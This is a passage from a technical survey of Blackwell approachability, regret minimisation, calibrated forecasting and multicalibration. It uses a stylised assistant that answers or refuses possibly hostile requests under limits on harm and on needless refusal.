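The reduction also works in reverse. For a learner with finitely many actions, *Pseudonorm Approachability and Applications to Regret Minimization* (Dann, Mansour et al., 2023) defines the payoff as the list of the learner's regrets against each fixed action. The target set is again the set of lists with no positive entry. If the learner knew the adversary's mixed action, it could play the best reply, making every regret in that round zero or negative. The target set is therefore response-satisfiable, so it is approachable by Blackwell's theorem. Any strategy that approaches it is a no-regret algorithm.

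Abernethy and colleagues prove this for any bounded convex set of choices $x$ with linear losses $\langle f, x\rangle$. Their payoff is the list $(\langle f,x\rangle, -f)$, which has one more entry than $f$. The inner product of this payoff with $(1, x')$ is $\langle f,x\rangle - \langle f,x'\rangle$, the regret against $x'$. The target set is the polar cone of the cone generated by all the points $(1,x')$.

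An extra coordinate also extends the first reduction to bounded convex target sets that are not cones. We put a 1 in front of every payoff and replace the target set $S$ with the cone generated by the points $(1, s)$ for $s$ in $S$. Hu and colleagues describe the slice of this cone at height $t$ as a copy of $S$ scaled by $t$, so the slice at height 1 is $S$ itself. A half-space $\langle w,z\rangle \le c$ that contains $S$ becomes the direction $(-c, w)$, whose first entry determines the position of the boundary. The distance to $S$ is at most $1 + \|S\|$ times the distance to the cone, where $\|S\|$ is the length of the longest vector in $S$.

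"Equivalent" here means that each kind of algorithm can be converted into the other, with the error still going to zero. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability* that the conversion can lose the best possible rate. The optimal regret per round can exceed the optimal distance by any factor, and can be positive even when the optimal distance is zero. This happens in the assistant's game if both limits are 1/2. Always playing $p = 1/2$ meets them from the first round, but a no-regret algorithm that has to choose directions against arbitrary excesses still has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. To preserve the rate in general, Dann and colleagues need a broader notion, improper $\phi$-regret, which compares the learner's choices with the result of applying a fixed transformation to them. The transformed choices may lie outside the set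 that the learner can choose from.

### Gradient equilibrium

Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues proved in 2026 that approachability is also equivalent to gradient equilibrium, a goal that Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani had introduced the year before. A sequence of decisions $\theta_t$ is in gradient equilibrium if the slopes of the losses at those decisions average out to zero:

$$\left\|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \nabla f_t(\theta_t)\right\| \to 0.$$

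Suppose a forecaster publishes an upper estimate of the number of harmful answers tomorrow and wants the true number to exceed it on 10% of days. The forecaster raises the estimate by 0.9 after a day on which the number exceeds it, and lowers it by 0.1 after any other day. If the daily numbers are bounded, so is the estimate. The increases and decreases must then nearly cancel, so the share of days on which the number exceeds the estimate approaches 10%, whatever the sequence of numbers. Meeting this target is different from having low regret, and Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that a sequence of decisions can achieve either one without the other.

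An approachability algorithm can reach gradient equilibrium by treating the negative gradient as the payoff and the single point zero as the target set. This works if the gradients are bounded and the negative gradient points back towards zero when the decision is large enough. A linear loss fails the second condition because its gradient is the same everywhere.

The other direction of the equivalence gives a simple proof for the multiplier rule. Start the multipliers at zero and remove the cap on their length. Let $c_t$ be the amount that the rule adds in round $t$ to bring negative entries up to zero. Summing the updates gives

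$$\bar g_T = \frac{\lambda_{T+1}}{\eta T} - \frac{1}{\eta T}\sum_{t=1}^T c_t.$$

The last term, including its minus sign, has no positive entries, so it lies in the target set. The average excess is therefore within $\|\lambda_{T+1}\|/(\eta T)$ of the target set. Because each action is safe in the direction $\lambda_t$, the squared length of the multiplier vector grows by at most $\eta^2G^2$ per round. Its length after $T$ rounds is at most $\eta G\sqrt{T}$, so the step size cancels and the average excess is within $G/\sqrt{T}$ of the target set.

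Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues describe this argument as the primal counterpart of Abernethy and colleagues' dual argument. The regret proof shows that no direction separates the average from the target set by much, while the equilibrium proof gives a point in the set that is close to the average.

Combining the reductions gives a no-regret algorithm that runs with a step size of 1, so the step size needs no tuning. The algorithm reaches the optimal rate without knowing the number of rounds or the size of the losses. The paper also converts regret guarantees into gradient equilibrium guarantees, both for bounds that shrink when the losses are predictable and for bounds that hold on every interval of time.

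### The cost of each extra constraint

An operator might have many more than two constraints, such as limits for many kinds of harm or separate limits for many groups of users. Suppose there are $m$ constraints and each excess is between −1 and 1. The payoff vector can then have length $\sqrt{m}$, and the bound $G/\sqrt{T}$ becomes $\sqrt{m/T}$.

If the operator cares about the worst single constraint, a different algorithm gives a much better bound. The largest average excess is a maximum over weights:

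$$\max_i \bar g_{T,i} = \max_{w}\ \langle w, \bar g_T\rangle,$$

where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The proof of the reduction applies unchanged with these weights as the allowed directions. The usual no-regret algorithm for such weights is multiplicative weights, which makes the weight on constraint $i$ proportional to

$$\exp\left(\eta\sum_{s<t} g_{s,i}\right).$$

Its regret is at most $\sqrt{2T\ln m}$, so no constraint's average excess is above $\sqrt{2\ln m/T}$. The table shows how many rounds each bound requires to guarantee an average excess of at most 0.05.

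| Constraints | Euclidean distance at most 0.05 | Worst average excess at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 800 | 555 |
| 1,000 | 400,000 | 5,527 |
| 1,000,000 | 400,000,000 | 11,053 |

The two columns give different guarantees. If 1,000 constraints are all violated equally, a Euclidean distance of 0.05 means an excess of only 0.0016 on each, while the other guarantee allows 0.05 on each. When each limit has to hold individually, though, the worst excess is usually the relevant quantity. The original reduction gives a regret of order $\sqrt{TK}$ against $K$ fixed actions, although $\sqrt{T\log K}$ is possible. Dann and colleagues (2023) attribute this known weakness to the choice of distance, credit earlier papers by Perchet, Shimkin and Kwon with the same observation, and obtain a similar saving for constrained reinforcement learning.

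The number of rounds needed grows only logarithmically with the number of constraints, but each round still takes more computation as constraints are added, because the algorithm stores and updates a weight for each one. This becomes impractical for swap regret, which has a constraint for every rule that maps each of the learner's actions to a replacement. With 10 actions, there are $10^{10}$ such rules. Dann and colleagues avoid listing the constraints by rewriting the largest violation as a distance in a smaller space, whose dimension is the product of the dimensions of the two players' action sets. Their method is efficient if the largest violation can be computed quickly. Its basic error bound is proportional to that product divided by $\sqrt{T}$, so multiplicative weights can have a better bound when there are few constraints and the action sets are large.

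### When the game changes or the limits are infeasible

So far, the game has been the same in every round and the limits have been jointly feasible. *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization* (Lee, Noarov and colleagues, 2022) drops both assumptions. At the start of each round, the adversary announces the action sets and loss functions, which can change from round to round. The learner then commits to a mixed action, which the adversary sees before choosing its own action. The learner wants to keep the largest of its $d$ total losses small.

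Their benchmark is the value of each round's game if the adversary had to move first:

$$w_t = \max_{y}\ \min_{x}\ \max_{j}\ \ell_{t,j}(x,y).$$

The adversary-moves-first regret is the learner's largest total loss minus the sum of the values $w_t$. In the assistant's game, $w_t$ is 1/4, whereas the assistant can guarantee no better than 1/2 in a single round when it moves first. In rounds where a mistaken answer does four times as much harm, $w_t$ is 4/9. If half of the rounds are like this, the benchmark averages about 0.347 per round.

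The algorithm puts multiplicative weights on the running totals and plays the mixed action that minimises the worst-case weighted cost. If the adversary moved first, the learner could keep every cost, and therefore the weighted cost, at or below $w_t$. The learner can guarantee the same bound on the weighted cost when it moves first, by the same minimax argument as in the proof of Blackwell's theorem. The regret is at most $4C\sqrt{T\ln d}$, where $C$ is the largest possible size of a cost.

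This helps when the limits are slightly too tight. The operator's limits of 0.2 on harm and 0.3 on needless refusal are infeasible. With the excesses over these limits as the losses, the adversary-moves-first value is 0.0025. The multiobjective algorithm therefore keeps both averages at most 0.0025 above their limits in the long run, and at most about 0.0052 above them after a million rounds. The operator doesn't need to know beforehand that the limits are infeasible, or by how much.

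The benchmark is lenient in one respect, because it stays at 1/4 per round even if every request is hostile and the assistant could have refused them all with zero loss. A stricter benchmark is the largest average loss of the best fixed action in hindsight. Lee, Noarov and colleagues note that no algorithm can have vanishing regret against that benchmark in general, and that earlier work by Kesselheim and Singla came within a factor of order $\log d$ of it.

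### Approaching several target sets at once

Sometimes the learner has several target sets, each with its own payoff function and perhaps its own specialised algorithm. Stacking the payoffs into one long list turns this into an ordinary approachability problem, but the learner may be unable to approach all the sets at once even if each is approachable alone. Hu and colleagues identify what else the learner needs.

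Each of the $m$ target sets keeps its own no-regret algorithm, which proposes a direction for that set. Another algorithm, using multiplicative weights, decides how much each set matters in the coming round. The learner then needs a subroutine that takes these directions and weights and returns an action that is safe for the weighted mixture, whatever the adversary does. If it exists, the error for each set is at most

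$$\frac{\text{Regret}^{(i)}_T + L\sqrt{2T\ln m}}{T},$$

where $\text{Regret}^{(i)}_T$ is the regret of that set's own algorithm and $L$ bounds the size of any single violation. If the subroutine is only approximately safe, its error is added to this bound.

The authors describe the reduction as a fairly direct extension of the one by Abernethy and colleagues. It adds modularity, since an algorithm built for one goal can be reused alongside others, and the overhead of coordinating them grows only with $\sqrt{\ln m}$. The hard part is the subroutine, which doesn't exist when the goals are incompatible. For example, if two costs always add up to 1 and are weighted equally, the weighted cost is 1/2 whatever the learner does.

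For prediction, the subroutine always exists. Hu and colleagues consider goals whose payoffs are all linear in the prediction error, the difference between the forecast and the outcome. A forecaster who knew the outcome probabilities could announce them, and the expected error would be zero for every goal at once. By the minimax theorem, there is therefore a randomised forecast that is safe, up to rounding, even when the probabilities are unknown. Hu and colleagues use this to combine calibration with multiaccuracy, which requires the forecast errors to be nearly uncorrelated with a chosen collection of functions of the input. If the collection is suitable, forecasts with both properties let users with different loss functions each choose good actions from the same forecast.

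## Calibrated forecasts as a route to meeting constraints

The assistant can't play $p = 1-q$ without knowing $q$, but it can forecast $q$ and act as if the forecast were right. Using the previous round's $q$ as the forecast failed against an adversary that alternated between hostile and harmless requests. Calibrated forecasts don't have this weakness, and Blackwell's theorem shows that a forecaster can produce them against any adversary.

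### What calibration measures

Before each round, a forecaster announces a probability $\hat q_t$ that the request will be hostile. The outcome $y_t$ is 1 if the request is hostile and 0 if it is harmless. The forecaster is calibrated if about 30% of requests are hostile in the rounds with a forecast of 0.3, and likewise for every other forecast it makes. Suppose it announced $\hat q$ in $n(\hat q)$ rounds, of which $h(\hat q)$ had hostile requests. The standard measure of error, as Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, define it, is

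$$\text{Cal}_T = \sum_{\hat q}\bigl|\,h(\hat q) - \hat q\, n(\hat q)\,\bigr|.$$

| Forecast | Rounds | Hostile requests implied | Hostile requests observed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

The total error here is 5 over 100 rounds, or 0.05 per round. Forecasts can match the observed frequencies and still be uninformative. Since 40 of the requests were hostile, a forecaster that announced 0.4 every time would have had no error, but its forecasts would never have distinguished one request from another.

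### Why the forecaster has to randomise

An adversary can defeat a deterministic forecaster in the same way it can defeat a deterministic assistant. It sends a hostile request whenever the forecast will be below 1/2, and a harmless one otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 1/2. For each value of $\hat q$, the errors are all in the same direction, so they don't cancel and the error per round never falls below 1/2. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) gives this argument and credits the impossibility result to 1985 papers by Dawid and Oakes. For any forecasting rule, Oakes (1985) built a random process whose true probability in each round is a fixed function of the rule's forecast.

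*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that a forecaster who randomises can win this game. The adversary may know the forecaster's algorithm, and so the probability of each possible forecast, but it must choose the outcome before seeing which forecast is drawn.

### Calibration as an approachability problem

Foster and Vohra's original proof of calibration was long. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) gives a much shorter one by writing calibration as a game with vector payoffs.

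Divide the range from 0 to 1 into $m$ equal intervals, and let the forecaster announce only their midpoints. The payoff vector has two entries for each interval. If the forecaster announces the midpoint of interval $i$ and the outcome is $y$, all the entries are zero except

$$\text{deficit}_i = \frac{i-1}{m} - y, \qquad \text{excess}_i = y - \frac{i}{m}.$$

The average deficit is positive if the observed frequency of hostile requests on those rounds is below the interval, and the average excess is positive if the frequency is above it. The target set consists of all vectors with no positive entry. When the average payoff is in this set, every observed frequency is inside its interval, so no forecast is off by more than $1/(2m)$.

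The set is response-satisfiable, because a forecaster who knew $q$ could announce the midpoint of the interval containing it. Blackwell's theorem therefore guarantees that some strategy works. Foster's version of the projection strategy is simple enough to run by hand:

1. If some forecast's observed frequency is inside its interval, or the forecaster has never used that forecast, announce it.
2. Otherwise, find two neighbouring intervals where the lower one has a positive average excess $E$ and the upper one has a positive average deficit $D$. Announce the lower midpoint with probability $D/(D+E)$ and the upper one with probability $E/(D+E)$.

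Such a pair always exists in step 2. A frequency can't be below 0 or above 1, so the lowest interval must have an excess and the highest a deficit. So some interval with an excess must sit directly below one with a deficit.

Suppose there are ten intervals and, after 100 rounds, each observed frequency is outside its own interval. The forecaster announced 0.35 in 20 rounds, of which 10 had hostile requests, so $E = (0.5-0.4)\times 0.2 = 0.02$. It announced 0.45 in 30 rounds, of which 9 had hostile requests, so $D = (0.4-0.3)\times 0.3 = 0.03$. It now announces 0.35 with probability 0.6 and 0.45 with probability 0.4.

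On average, a hostile request would add $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$ to the lower forecast's total excess and take $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$ off the upper forecast's total deficit. Weighted by the current errors, these changes are $0.02 \times 0.36$ and $0.03 \times 0.24$, which are equal and cancel. A harmless request reverses both changes, and they cancel again. This satisfies the condition in Blackwell's proof that the next payoff must not push the average further in the direction of the current error.

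The forecaster needs to randomize only between two adjacent values, but it must announce the value it draws. Mannor and Stoltz (2009) point out in *A Geometric Proof of Calibration* that announcing the mean of the random forecast instead (0.39 in this example) would make the rule deterministic, and the adversary could defeat it.

The choice of $m$ involves a compromise, because finer intervals leave fewer rounds in which to correct each forecast. No payoff vector is longer than $\sqrt2$, so the expected distance to the target set is at most $\sqrt{2/T}$, by the same recursion as for the projection strategy. At most $m$ entries can be positive at once, so their sum is at most $\sqrt m$ times the distance. Adding the rounding error gives an expected calibration error per round of at most

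$$\frac{1}{2m} + \sqrt{\frac{2m}{T}}.$$

With $m$ close to $T^{1/3}$, both terms shrink like $T^{-1/3}$, so the total error grows like $T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds and 80 intervals, the bound is about 0.019 per round.

### From forecasts to constraints

Let $S$ be a convex, response-satisfiable target set. For each forecast $\hat q$, let $b(\hat q)$ be an action that would put the expected payoff in $S$ if the forecast were correct. The learner plays $b(\hat q_t)$ in round $t$.

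Write $\Delta(\hat q) = \ell(b(\hat q),1) - \ell(b(\hat q),0)$ for the difference that a hostile request makes to the payoff of that action. The payoff is linear in the probability of a hostile request, so the payoff in round $t$ differs from the one that the forecast implied by $(y_t - \hat q_t)\,\Delta(\hat q_t)$. Averaging over all rounds and collecting those with the same forecast gives

$$\bar\ell_T = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \ell(b(\hat q_t),\hat q_t) \;+\; \frac1T\sum_{\hat q}\bigl(h(\hat q)-\hat q\,n(\hat q)\bigr)\,\Delta(\hat q).$$

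The first term is an average of points in $S$, so it is in $S$ by convexity. The brackets in the second term are the calibration errors. If no $\Delta(\hat q)$ is longer than $L$, then

$$\text{dist}(\bar\ell_T, S) \;\le\; L\,\frac{\text{Cal}_T}{T}.$$

*High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (Fishelson and Mohri, 2026) proves this for outcomes and actions of any dimension. *Calibration and Internal no-Regret with Partial Monitoring* (Perchet, 2010) had earlier used calibration in this way to complete a cycle of reductions. Approachability gives algorithms with no internal regret (regret computed separately for the rounds in which the learner played each action), those algorithms give calibrated forecasts, and calibrated forecasts give approachability.

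With limits of 1/4, the assistant answers with probability $1-\hat q$. Then $\Delta(\hat q) = (1-\hat q, -\hat q)$. This vector has length at most 1, so the distance from the average costs to the target set is at most the calibration error per round.

Calibrated forecasting is slower than the projection strategy at meeting one fixed pair of limits. After a million rounds, the bound from Foster's forecaster is 0.019, while the projection strategy's is about 0.001. The forecasts can make up for this by responding to how hostile the adversary is. If every request is hostile, a calibrated forecaster's average forecast has to approach 1, so the assistant's average harm approaches zero, whereas the projection strategy only guarantees the limit of 1/4.

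The forecasts also don't depend on the limits, so several decision makers with different constraints can share them. *Online Omniprediction with Long-Term Constraints* (Bechavod, Lu and Roth, 2025) designs forecasts for many agents, each with its own utility function and constraints. Every agent's regret grows at most like $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, and its cumulative violation stays below a constant. A follow-up, *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (Bechavod, Lu and Roth, 2025), bounds each agent's regret against a changing sequence of actions. The agents keep no record of past rounds and solve a one-round constrained problem with each new forecast.

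### What biased forecasts do

Suppose that half of all requests are hostile but the forecaster always announces 0.3. The assistant answers with probability 0.7, so if the forecast were correct, average harm and average needless refusal would both be 0.21. Instead, average harm is $0.7\times0.5 = 0.35$ and average needless refusal is $0.3\times 0.5 = 0.15$. In general, a forecast $\hat q$ that is too low by $\beta$ raises harm by $\beta(1-\hat q)$ and lowers needless refusal by $\beta\hat q$, relative to their predicted values. More rounds don't help, because the calibration error stays at 0.2 per round.

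| Forecast | Share of requests that are hostile | Average harm | Average needless refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 0.3 in half of the rounds, 0.7 in the others | 0.7 when the forecast is 0.3, 0.3 when it is 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The forecasts in the last row are right on average, since the mean forecast and the share of hostile requests are both 0.5. Both costs still exceed the limit, because the assistant answers most often when requests are most likely to be hostile. The copying assistant was an extreme case, since its forecast was 0 before every hostile request and 1 before every harmless one. Calibration therefore has to hold for each forecast value separately.

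### Constraints for each group

The same problem can arise across groups of users. Suppose the assistant can see whether a request comes from a new or a returning user. Half of the requests come from each group, and 80% of new users' requests and 20% of returning users' requests are hostile. A forecaster that always announces 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, and the assistant's average harm and average needless refusal are both 0.25. But average harm is 0.4 on new users' requests, and average needless refusal is 0.4 on returning users' requests.

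Multicalibration requires the forecasts to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, cite a 2018 paper by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues for this kind of calibration across subpopulations. For a group $G$ with $T_G$ rounds, the error is

$$\text{Cal}_G = \sum_{\hat q}\;\Bigl|\sum_{t \in G:\ \hat q_t = \hat q}(y_t - \hat q)\Bigr|.$$

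Applying the argument for constraints to the group's rounds alone shows that the group's average payoff is within $L\,\text{Cal}_G/T_G$ of the target set. In the example, a multicalibrated forecaster must announce values near 0.8 for new users and 0.2 for returning ones. The assistant then answers new users with probability 0.2 and returning users with probability 0.8, and both costs are 0.16 in each group.

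Running a separate forecaster for each group works only if the groups don't overlap. If they do, a medical question from a new user would get two different forecasts. Splitting users by which of the $k$ groups they belong to avoids this, but creates up to $2^k$ cells, most of them with few rounds.

Approachability handles overlapping groups directly. Each group gets its own copy of Foster's deficits and excesses, and a round counts in every group to which the request belongs. The target set is still response-satisfiable, because the midpoint of the interval containing the true $q$ is a good forecast for all groups at once. With $m$ intervals and $k$ groups there are $2mk$ constraints, and multiplicative weights keeps the largest expected average violation below $\sqrt{2\ln(2mk)/T}$. With ten intervals, reducing this bound to 0.01 takes about 60,000 rounds for one group and about 198,000 for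 a thousand groups.

This bound is much weaker for small groups. The averages are over all rounds, so a group with 1% of the requests can never have an entry above 0.01, and a bound of 0.01 holds automatically. A bound of 0.01 on the average over the group's own rounds would require an overall bound of 0.0001, which takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

### The best known rates

Foster and Vohra's $T^{2/3}$ bound stood for more than two decades. In *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024), Dagan, Golowich and colleagues lowered the exponent by an unspecified constant. In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson gave the first explicit improvement, a bound of order $T^{0.662942288}$.

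Both results rely on a game called sign preservation with reuse, which is played on a row of cells. In each round, the pointing player picks an empty cell. The labelling player may erase any minus signs to the left of that cell and any plus signs to its right, and then must put a plus or a minus in it. The pointing player wants many signs to remain at the end, and the labelling player wants few.

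Each cell represents a small range of forecasts, and a sign represents an uncorrected bias, with a plus where past forecasts were too low and a minus where they were too high. If the true probability in a later round is below a forecast marked with a plus, the forecaster can repeat that forecast, and the opposite error cancels part of the bias. This is why the labelling player may erase plus signs to the right. A good labelling strategy leaves few biases uncorrected, which keeps calibration error low.

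The reduction first assumes that the forecaster knows the true probability in each round, then removes this assumption with the minimax theorem. The theorem proves that a strategy exists but does not give an efficient way to compute it. Zhang's *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (2026) gives a forecaster that runs in polynomial time. According to Dai and Fishelson, this forecaster adds a correction based on Blackwell's theorem to control the error from using estimates in place of the true probabilities.

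A simple lower bound on calibration error comes from coin flips. If each request is hostile with probability 1/2 and the forecaster always announces 1/2, the number of hostile requests still differs from $T/2$ by order $\sqrt T$. Qiao and Valiant's *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (2020) was the first to improve on this, with a bound of order $T^{0.528}$. Dagan and colleagues raised the exponent to 0.54389, using an oblivious adversary. Ji and Gu still give this as the best lower bound in November 2026.

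| Bound on total calibration error | Order | Value for a million rounds, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, 1998 | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
| Upper bound, 2026 | $T^{0.66294}$ | 9,500 |
| Lower bound, 2024 | $T^{0.54389}$ | 1,830 |
| Lower bound from coin flips | $T^{1/2}$ | 1,000 |

The recent improvement in the upper bound matters mainly because it shows that the exponent can be lower than 2/3. At a million rounds, it reduces the bound by about 5%. The true exponent could still be anywhere between the known lower and upper bounds.

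### When a weaker kind of calibration is enough

The standard error treats forecasts of 0.500 and 0.501 as unrelated. Smooth calibration error groups nearby forecasts together:

$$\text{smCal}_T = \sup_{f}\ \sum_{t=1}^T f(\hat q_t)\,(y_t-\hat q_t),$$

where $f$ takes values between −1 and 1 and never changes faster than its argument. For the assistant with limits of 1/4, this is all that the constraint argument needs. The calibration errors enter its two average costs with weights $1-\hat q$ and $-\hat q$, and both are allowed choices of $f$. Neither average can therefore exceed 1/4 by more than $\text{smCal}_T/T$.

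This restores the $1/\sqrt T$ rate. The forecaster no longer has to randomise, although the assistant still randomises when it decides whether to answer. Ji and Gu report that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found a deterministic forecaster in 2025 whose forecasts are always within a total distance of $2\sqrt T + 1$ of a perfectly calibrated sequence. Smooth calibration error is at most twice this distance, so after a million rounds the assistant's expected costs exceed their limits by at most about 0.004.

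Smooth calibration is not enough if the action jumps at a threshold. Suppose the two costs may sum to at most 1/2, and the assistant answers whenever the forecast is below 1/2 and refuses otherwise. This meets the limit if the forecasts are correct. But suppose the forecasts alternate between 0.499 before hostile requests and 0.501 before harmless ones. The smooth error is only about 0.0005 per round, but the assistant answers every hostile request and refuses every harmless one, so the two costs sum to 1. An assistant that answered with probability $1-\hat q$ would keep each cost at about 0.25.

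Ji and Gu proved that no forecaster can achieve a smooth error of smaller order than $\sqrt T$. Against coin flips, a forecaster can keep the smooth error down to a power of $\log T$ by shading its forecasts slightly to offset past errors, so the proof uses a different adversary. This adversary penalizes shading by making hostile requests more likely when past forecasts have been too low overall, and less likely when they have been too high. Once the accumulated error reaches $\sqrt T/3$, the adversary repeats the same outcome for the rest of the game, and the error can't shrink again.

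### More than two outcomes

If requests come in many kinds, each with a different loss, the forecaster has to announce a probability for every kind. Mannor and Stoltz prove that calibration is still possible with any finite number of outcomes. Their proof takes ten lines because the response condition requires only a grid of forecasts with a point near every possible distribution.

The grid also makes computation slow when there are many outcomes. For two outcomes, Abernethy and colleagues gave an algorithm whose running time grows only like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for an error of $\varepsilon$ per round. With $A$ outcomes, the grid has on the order of $\varepsilon^{-(A-1)}$ points, and each round of Mannor and Stoltz's method takes time of order $\varepsilon^{-(A+1)}$. An error of 0.1 with ten outcomes requires about a billion grid points.

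Fishelson and Mohri avoid the grid. After each round, their algorithm stores a weighted average of all past outcomes, with weights proportional to 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, starting from the most recent. In the next round, it picks one of the stored averages at random, with probabilities that follow the same pattern, and announces it. For $d$ outcomes, or for $d$ separate yes-or-no events, it needs $d^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ rounds, while grid methods need $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(d)}$. Ignoring the constants in the exponents, an error of 0.1 with 100 outcomes takes $10^{20}$ rounds instead of $10^{100}$.

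The exponent still depends on the accuracy, so the guarantee requires far too many rounds to be practical for small errors. In some approachability problems, Fishelson and Mohri can remove the dependence on dimension by analysing the learner's responses together with the forecasts. The distance to the target set then shrinks like $1/\log T$, so halving the bound requires squaring the number of rounds instead of quadrupling it.

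## Maximising reward when the adversary controls the constraints

So far, every quantity has had a limit, and the learner has succeeded if all the limits held. Often an operator instead wants to maximise a reward while keeping one other quantity within a limit. Suppose the assistant earns a reward of 1 whenever it answers a harmless request, and its average harm must stay at or below 1/4. If it answers with probability $p$ and a share $q$ of requests are hostile, its expected reward is $p(1-q)$ and its expected harm is $pq$.

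If the assistant treats a minimum reward as one more limit and uses the projection strategy, the only reward it can guarantee is zero, because the adversary may send only hostile requests. A guarantee that rises when the adversary turns out to be mild would be more useful.

### The reward-in-hindsight

Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, studied a benchmark of this kind. The reward-in-hindsight is the highest average reward that a fixed mixed action could have earned against the adversary's actual frequencies while meeting the constraints on average. Write $R(p,q)$ for the expected reward, $C(p,q)$ for the expected penalty and $c_0$ for its limit. Then

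$$r^*(q) = \max_p\ R(p,q) \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(p,q) \le c_0.$$

For the assistant, this works out as

$$r^*(q) = \begin{cases} 1-q & \text{if } q \le \tfrac14,\\[2pt] \dfrac{1-q}{4q} & \text{if } q > \tfrac14.\end{cases}$$

If a fifth of requests were hostile, the assistant could have answered every request, with harm of 0.2 and a reward of 0.8. If half were hostile, it could have answered only half of all requests, with a reward of 0.25.

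Mannor and Tsitsiklis's team call a benchmark attainable if the learner has a strategy whose long-run average reward is at least the benchmark and whose long-run average penalty meets the limit, whatever the adversary does. Without constraints, $r^*$ is the benchmark used in ordinary regret, so any no-regret algorithm attains it. The team proved that $r^*$ is not attainable in general when there are constraints.

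### A game in which hindsight is out of reach

In their counterexample, the learner and the adversary each have two actions, and the average of a single penalty must not exceed zero. The learner picks the row and the adversary picks the column.

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| First row | reward 1, penalty −1 | reward 1, penalty +1 |
| Second row | reward 0, penalty −1 | reward −1, penalty −1 |

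Let $q$ be the fraction of rounds in which the adversary picks the second column. If $q$ is at most 1/2, always playing the first row meets the constraint and earns 1. For larger $q$, the learner can play the first row in at most a fraction $1/(2q)$ of the rounds, so the reward-in-hindsight is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{2q} - q$, which falls from 1 at $q = 1/2$ to 0 at $q = 1$.

The adversary alternates between blocks of the two columns:

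1. It plays the second column for at least one round, and continues until the learner's overall share of first-row choices is 3/4 or less.
2. It plays the first column for as many rounds as step 1 lasted, then goes back to step 1.

If the learner meets the constraint in the long run, step 1 always ends. If it never ended, $q$ would approach 1, and the constraint would force the learner's share of first-row choices down towards 1/2.

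At the end of each step 2, the adversary has played both columns equally often, so $q = 1/2$ and the benchmark is 1. When step 1 ended, the learner had played the first row in at most 3/4 of the rounds so far, and those rounds make up at least half of the total at the end of step 2. Even if the learner played the first row throughout step 2, its overall share is at most 7/8. The second row never earns more than 0, so the average reward is also at most 7/8. This happens infinitely often, so the average reward repeatedly falls at least 1/8 below the benchmark.

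In the second column, reward and penalty are equal, so every unit of reward uses up a unit of the penalty the constraint allows. In the first column, the penalty is −1 whatever the learner does. The hindsight strategy exceeds this allowance during step 1 and relies on step 2 to make up for it. A learner can't safely do this, because the adversary may never switch to the first column.

### The highest attainable benchmark

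The vector payoff consists of the reward, the penalty and a record of the adversary's column. The target set requires the average reward to be at least $r^*(q)$ and the average penalty to be within its limit. This set is response-satisfiable, because a learner who knew $q$ could play the hindsight action. But it isn't convex, so Blackwell's theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner can approach it. A reward of 1 is enough at $q = 0$ and a reward of 0 is enough at $q = 1$, but their midpoint, a reward of 1/2 at $q = 1/2$, falls short of the required reward of 1.

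We can fix this by replacing $r^*$ with its closed convex hull $r^c$, the highest convex function that is nowhere above $r^*$. The target set is then convex and still response-satisfiable, so it is approachable. In the two-by-two game, the hull is the line $1-q$, which joins the two ends of the graph of $r^*$. At $q = 1/2$, the learner can therefore guarantee a reward of 1/2, while the hindsight benchmark is 1.

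When there is only one constraint, no continuous benchmark above the hull is attainable. To see why in this game, suppose the adversary plays the second column for the first half of a very long block and the first column for the second half. At the halfway point, the average penalty must be about zero or less, because the adversary might never switch. Reward equals penalty in the second column, so the learner has gained almost no reward by then. It can gain at most 1 per round afterwards, so its average reward over the block is at most about 1/2. If the adversary repeats this with ever longer blocks, everything before the current block becomes negligible.

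For the assistant, the hull is $1 - \tfrac{25}{16}q$ up to $q = 0.4$ and equals $r^*$ after that. Suppose 40% of requests are hostile in the first half of a long run and none are in the second, so 20% are hostile overall. To keep average harm at 1/4 in the first half, the assistant can answer with probability at most 0.625, which gives a reward of 0.375 per round. In the second half, its reward is 1 per round. Its average reward is therefore 0.6875, compared with 0.8 for an assistant that knew it could answer everything.

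In the general proof, the adversary starts with the frequencies at which a slightly looser limit would raise the reward most. With several constraints, the frequencies can't be put in a single order, and Mannor and colleagues left open whether the learner can do better than the hull in that case.

The impossibility result also holds only when both sides influence the penalty. If only the learner does, each permitted mixed action earns a reward that is linear in $q$. The reward-in-hindsight $r^*$ is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex, equals its own hull and is attainable. A rule that the assistant may refuse at most 30% of requests is this kind of constraint, but a limit on harm is not. If only the adversary influences the penalty and the constraint is always feasible, $r^*$ is also attainable, because the constraint never restricts the learner.

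### Attaining the hull with calibrated forecasts

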